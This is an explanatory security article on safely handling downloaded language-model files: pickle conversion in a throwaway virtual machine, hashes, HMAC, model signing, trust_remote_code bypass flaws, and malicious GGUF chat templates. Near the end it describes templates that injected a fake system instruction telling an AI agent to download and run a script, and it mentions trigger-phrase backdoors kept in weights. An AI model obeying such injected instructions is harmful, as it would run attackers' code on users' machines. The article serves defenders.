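People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of settings, a table of tensors and the weights, in that order. Programs such as llama.cpp read it without Python, and the format has no equivalent of pickle's REDUCE opcode. Unlike safetensors, GGUF stores the model's settings, including the chat template, in the same file as the weights.

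Other formats may also hold more than data. According to Kellas and colleagues, TorchScript and H5 (a format that Keras uses) can contain executable parts. They also say that ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel permit operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, though they knew of no real attacks. A recipient who has avoided pickle should still check what the replacement format allows a file to do.

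### Converting a file that exists only as pickle

If the publisher won't provide a copy in a safer format, the user has to load the pickle to make one, which runs any payload it contains.

Dahlgren and colleagues found that Safetensors' own conversion script called `torch.load` without restrictions, so a malicious model could have run code during the conversion. The script's documentation described the output as safe but did not warn about the input. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer later used a malicious PyTorch model to demonstrate an attack on Hugging Face's online conversion service. With an online converter, users don't have to load the pickle file on their own machines, but they have to trust the converter's output.

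A careful conversion has six steps:

1. Create a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Install PyTorch, safetensors and any library the model needs.
2. Copy the pickle in. Then disconnect the network, remove shared folders, and make sure the machine holds no passwords, keys or tokens.
3. Load the pickle and write only its tensors to a new file.
4. Copy out that one file and nothing else.
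5. Destroy the virtual machine, including any saved snapshots.
6. Check the new file outside, with a separate installation of safetensors.

For a state dict, the script in step 3 can be short:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

state = torch.load("model.pth", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
tensors = {name: t.clone().contiguous()
           for name, t in state.items() if isinstance(t, torch.Tensor)}
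save_file(tensors, "model.safetensors")
```

The conversion doesn't need a graphics card, so `map_location="cpu"` puts every tensor in ordinary memory. `clone` gives each tensor a separate copy of its numbers, and `contiguous` arranges them in the order safetensors requires. Many checkpoints store the parameters one level down, for example in `state["state_dict"]`, and the script then has to read them from there.

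The script uses `weights_only` even inside the virtual machine because there is no reason to give up that protection. The virtual machine is still worth using because, before PyTorch 2.10.0, a file could corrupt memory despite `weights_only` (OSV, *CVE-2026-24747*, 2026). If the restricted loader refuses a file and the refused names look legitimate, the virtual machine is the only place where it is reasonable to set `weights_only` to `False`.

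The user should assume that a payload ran and took over the virtual machine. It could have replaced `save_file`, so even the output may not be what its name suggests. Outside, this script opens it as a stranger's file:

```python
from safetensors import safe_open

with safe_open("model.safetensors", framework="pt") as f:
    for name in f.keys():
        t = f.get_tensor(name)
        print(name, t.dtype, tuple(t.shape), t.isfinite().all().item())
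```

The safetensors loader stops with an error if the file is a renamed pickle file. The last value in each line is `False` if the tensor contains infinity or "not a number". The format allows these values, but a working model rarely contains them. The names and shapes should match the model's published design. For Inkawhich's image classifier, the file should have ten tensors, the first with the shape 6 × 3 × 5 × 5, and 248,024 bytes of data (62,006 parameters × 4 bytes each).

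Afterwards, the team should remove the original pickle from every folder its programs read. Kellas and colleagues point out that publishers often keep the old pickle next to the converted copy, where it remains a risk. In Transformers, setting `use_safetensors=True` makes loading fail if there is no safetensors file, so the library can't fall back on the pickle.

### Why a container may not be enough

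Many engineers would isolate the load in a container, using a program such as Docker. A container separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the machine but shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a payload that exploits a kernel flaw can escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker inside it would also need a flaw in the virtualisation software, which is harder to find.

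Careless settings are probably a bigger problem than kernel flaws. Docker gives a container network access by default, and people often share their home folder with it to avoid copying files, or pass it an access token so that it can download the model. A payload can then reach those files or that token without escaping the container. A container with no network, no credentials and only one shared folder is still much safer than loading the file directly on a normal laptop. For a file from a stranger, a virtual machine or an old computer that the user can wipe is safer than a container.

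### Conversion keeps bad weights

Converting a pickle file to safetensors drops its instructions but keeps its weights unchanged. If someone trained the model to give bad answers when a certain phrase appears, the converted model will do so too. Watching the virtual machine during the load won't detect this, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights and shows up only when someone uses the model.

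A payload can also change the weights during the conversion, as Sleepy Pickle does, leaving the new file with the altered numbers but not the code that altered them. The restricted loader prevents ordinary payloads from doing this. After an unrestricted load, the user can compare the new file with the raw numbers in the original archive. Python's zipfile module can extract the `data/` folder without unpickling `data.pkl`, and the disassembly shows which block belongs to which tensor. If a tensor fills a whole block in the usual order, and the archive's `byteorder` entry is `little`, its bytes should be identical in both files.

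Converting a pickle on an isolated machine without suspicious activity isn't evidence that the original file is safe, because a payload may run only when the machine has a network connection or is set to a particular time zone.

### Hashes and HMAC

The team also needs to be sure that its server loads the same file that someone checked. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. On Linux, `sha256sum model.safetensors` calculates this fingerprint.

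A hash protects against tampering only if the correct value comes from somewhere an attacker can't edit. If the hash is on the same page as the download, whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too, and the comparison will detect only accidental damage.

HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) adds a secret key to the calculation, so only someone who has the key can produce the right code for a file. *CWE-502*, a guide for Python programmers by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), applies HMAC to pickle. The saving program stores a code with the data. The loading program recalculates the code before calling `pickle.loads` and stops if the two don't match. The guide warns that its example handles the key badly by printing it on the screen, which a real program must never do.

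For a training job that reloads its own checkpoints, the same idea looks like this:

```python
import hmac, io, torch

with open("last.ckpt", "rb") as f:
    data = f.read()
found = hmac.new(key, data, "sha256").hexdigest()
if not hmac.compare_digest(found, expected):
    raise ValueError("the checkpoint has changed")
state = torch.load(io.BytesIO(data), weights_only=True)
```

The check has to come before the load, because a payload that has already run could change the result of the check. The script reads the file once and loads the same bytes it checked. If it opened the file again to load it, someone with access to the folder could swap the file between the check and the load.

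HMAC suits a team that can keep a key in a protected store. Someone who can write to the checkpoint folder but can't read the key can't forge a checkpoint. HMAC doesn't help against a person or payload inside the training job, because the job has the key. It also doesn't work for public models, because every recipient would need the key and could then forge files for the others.

### What a signature establishes

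Digital signatures don't need a shared key. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key without being able to create new signatures.

A model usually consists of several files, so the current standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), uses one signature for a list of them. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the list contains the hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model). The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. To verify the model, a program checks the signature, recalculates the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the list.

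With a free tool from the project, verification takes one command:

```
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER --signature model.sig \
  --identity "EXPECTED_SIGNER" --identity_provider "PROVIDER"
```

The expected signer is the most important part, because anyone can create a valid signature under their own name. The recipient has to know in advance whose signature the model should have. The command uses Sigstore, a service that lets publishers sign with an existing online account instead of guarding a key for years. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the tool, describes signed models as resistant to tampering. Organisations can also use their own keys and certificates.

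A valid signature means that the signer vouched for exactly these files, not that they are harmless. The AI agent that published the credential stealers JFrog found could have signed them all. An honest publisher can also sign a bad model by mistake, for instance if an insider changed a checkpoint beforehand. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends signing as soon as training produces a file.

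| Check | What the recipient needs | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| hash | the correct hash from a trustworthy source | the file is the one somebody hashed |
| HMAC | the secret key | someone with the key approved these bytes |
| signature | the expected signer's identity or public key | that signer approved these files |

CoSAI advises recipients to check a signature after downloading and again immediately before loading. It also suggests that an organisation may have rules the signature doesn't cover, such as a ban on pickle. Such a ban is sensible because a signed pickle still runs code when loaded, and the signature only identifies whose code it is.

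### Where model signing stands in 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle among the sites that have integrated OMS.

Far fewer programs check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studied how models reach servers run by Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs on many machines. A server often downloads its model at startup from an address whose contents can change, without comparing the model with anything. Verification at this stage was still manual in July 2026. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks signed models in Kubernetes, but an administrator must set it up for each service, and it checks files only after another component has downloaded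 them.

Kliukovkin proposed building the check into the component that downloads the model, and measured the delay this caused. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so speed is a poor reason to skip it, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The proposal was still under review when the paper appeared. Even with this check, another program with write access to the same storage could change the model before it is loaded.

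*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature. The publisher's signature on a pickle doesn't cover a safetensors file that a colleague made from it, so the team has to sign or at least hash the new file itself.

This is a serious weakness for GGUF. Most GGUF files are quantized, meaning that their weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory, and the person who quantized them is often not the original publisher. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories to find out whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get the same file. None recorded enough information, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment, though the source material was available for 148 of them. When Liu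 and Tsai worked out two missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The problem therefore seems to be poor record-keeping more than anything inherent in the files, but for now users mostly have to trust whoever quantized the model.

A signature can also leave part of a release unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the accompanying templates and configuration files, which its attack changed. Signing the whole release and verifying it before use would have stopped the attack, but the paper found that publishers on open sites rarely do this.

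### Code that comes with safe weights

Those other files matter even when the weights are in safetensors. The Transformers library includes code for hundreds of model designs. For a new design, the publisher can put Python files in the repository and name them in `config.json`. The library downloads and runs these files if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

This option lets the repository's author run any code, just as an unrestricted pickle does, although the code is at least ordinary Python that a person can read. Anyone who needs the option should read the code first and use `revision` to fix the exact version, because the author could otherwise change the code later. The default is `False`, and most well-known models work without it.

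In 2026 several flaws weakened this protection. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, which has about seven million downloads a month. The security company Zafran found that a repository could run code without the user's permission. All three flaws arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another.

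In the first, the loader looked for a Python file under a name that the check hadn't considered. The second relied on a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two downloads. If the author changed the configuration during the gap, the library checked the old version and loaded the new one. This could work in a popular repository, whose author could make the change briefly, undo it, and catch whoever happened to be downloading. The third covered several variants, one of which skipped the check when the user loaded a local copy. On 1 May, almost three months before Zafran published the details, Hugging Face fixed the flaws by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Users need diffusers 0.38.0 or later.

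Penligent's *CVE-2026-4372, the Transformers Config Bug That Broke Model Loading* describes a similar flaw in Transformers versions before 5.3.0 that let a setting in `config.json` run an attacker's code without the user's permission.

A milder case followed in September. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved one kind of Python file from a repository before asking the user whether to trust it. If the user refused, the library didn't run the file but left it in the cache, the folder where the library keeps downloads. Loading a trusted model later might then use that file if programs reuse the folder. No fix was available when CERT/CC published the note. CERT/CC advised users to inspect or empty `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` periodically and to avoid the affected function, `load_custom_generate()`, with untrusted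 repositories.

### Templates and hidden data

In November, Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models among 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories. The models misused the chat template, which can add text to a conversation without displaying it to the user. They did not exploit any flaw in a loader. Programs that run GGUF files process the template in a restricted environment where it can't call the operating system, so the attackers targeted whoever would read the text.

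Two attackers were responsible. One wrote a template that inserted a fake system instruction when the user typed a certain phrase, telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The other ran the main campaign, in which the model began every answer with the command for unpacking a hidden remote-control program. The program was stored after the last tensor, in a part of the file that loaders never read. In one model, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In another, the attacker compressed the program to remove the patterns that antivirus programs recognise.

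The number of victims may be lower than the 2,428 downloads, since one person can download a model several times and may never run the command. The scan concentrated on GGUF, so the site may host more such models than the five it found.

Safetensors prevents only half of this attack. Its loader rejects a file with extra data at the end, but, as Düzgün points out, safetensors models have chat templates too. Publishers normally keep them outside the weights, in `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`. A template is text, so before using the model a recipient can check it for instructions or commands unrelated to formatting a conversation. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, finds suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

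The second attacker uploaded the models and later changed their templates, on 26 November. Because GGUF keeps the template in the same file as the weights, a user who had recorded the earlier file's hash would have noticed the change. But the hash would not have revealed the hidden program, which was already in the file.
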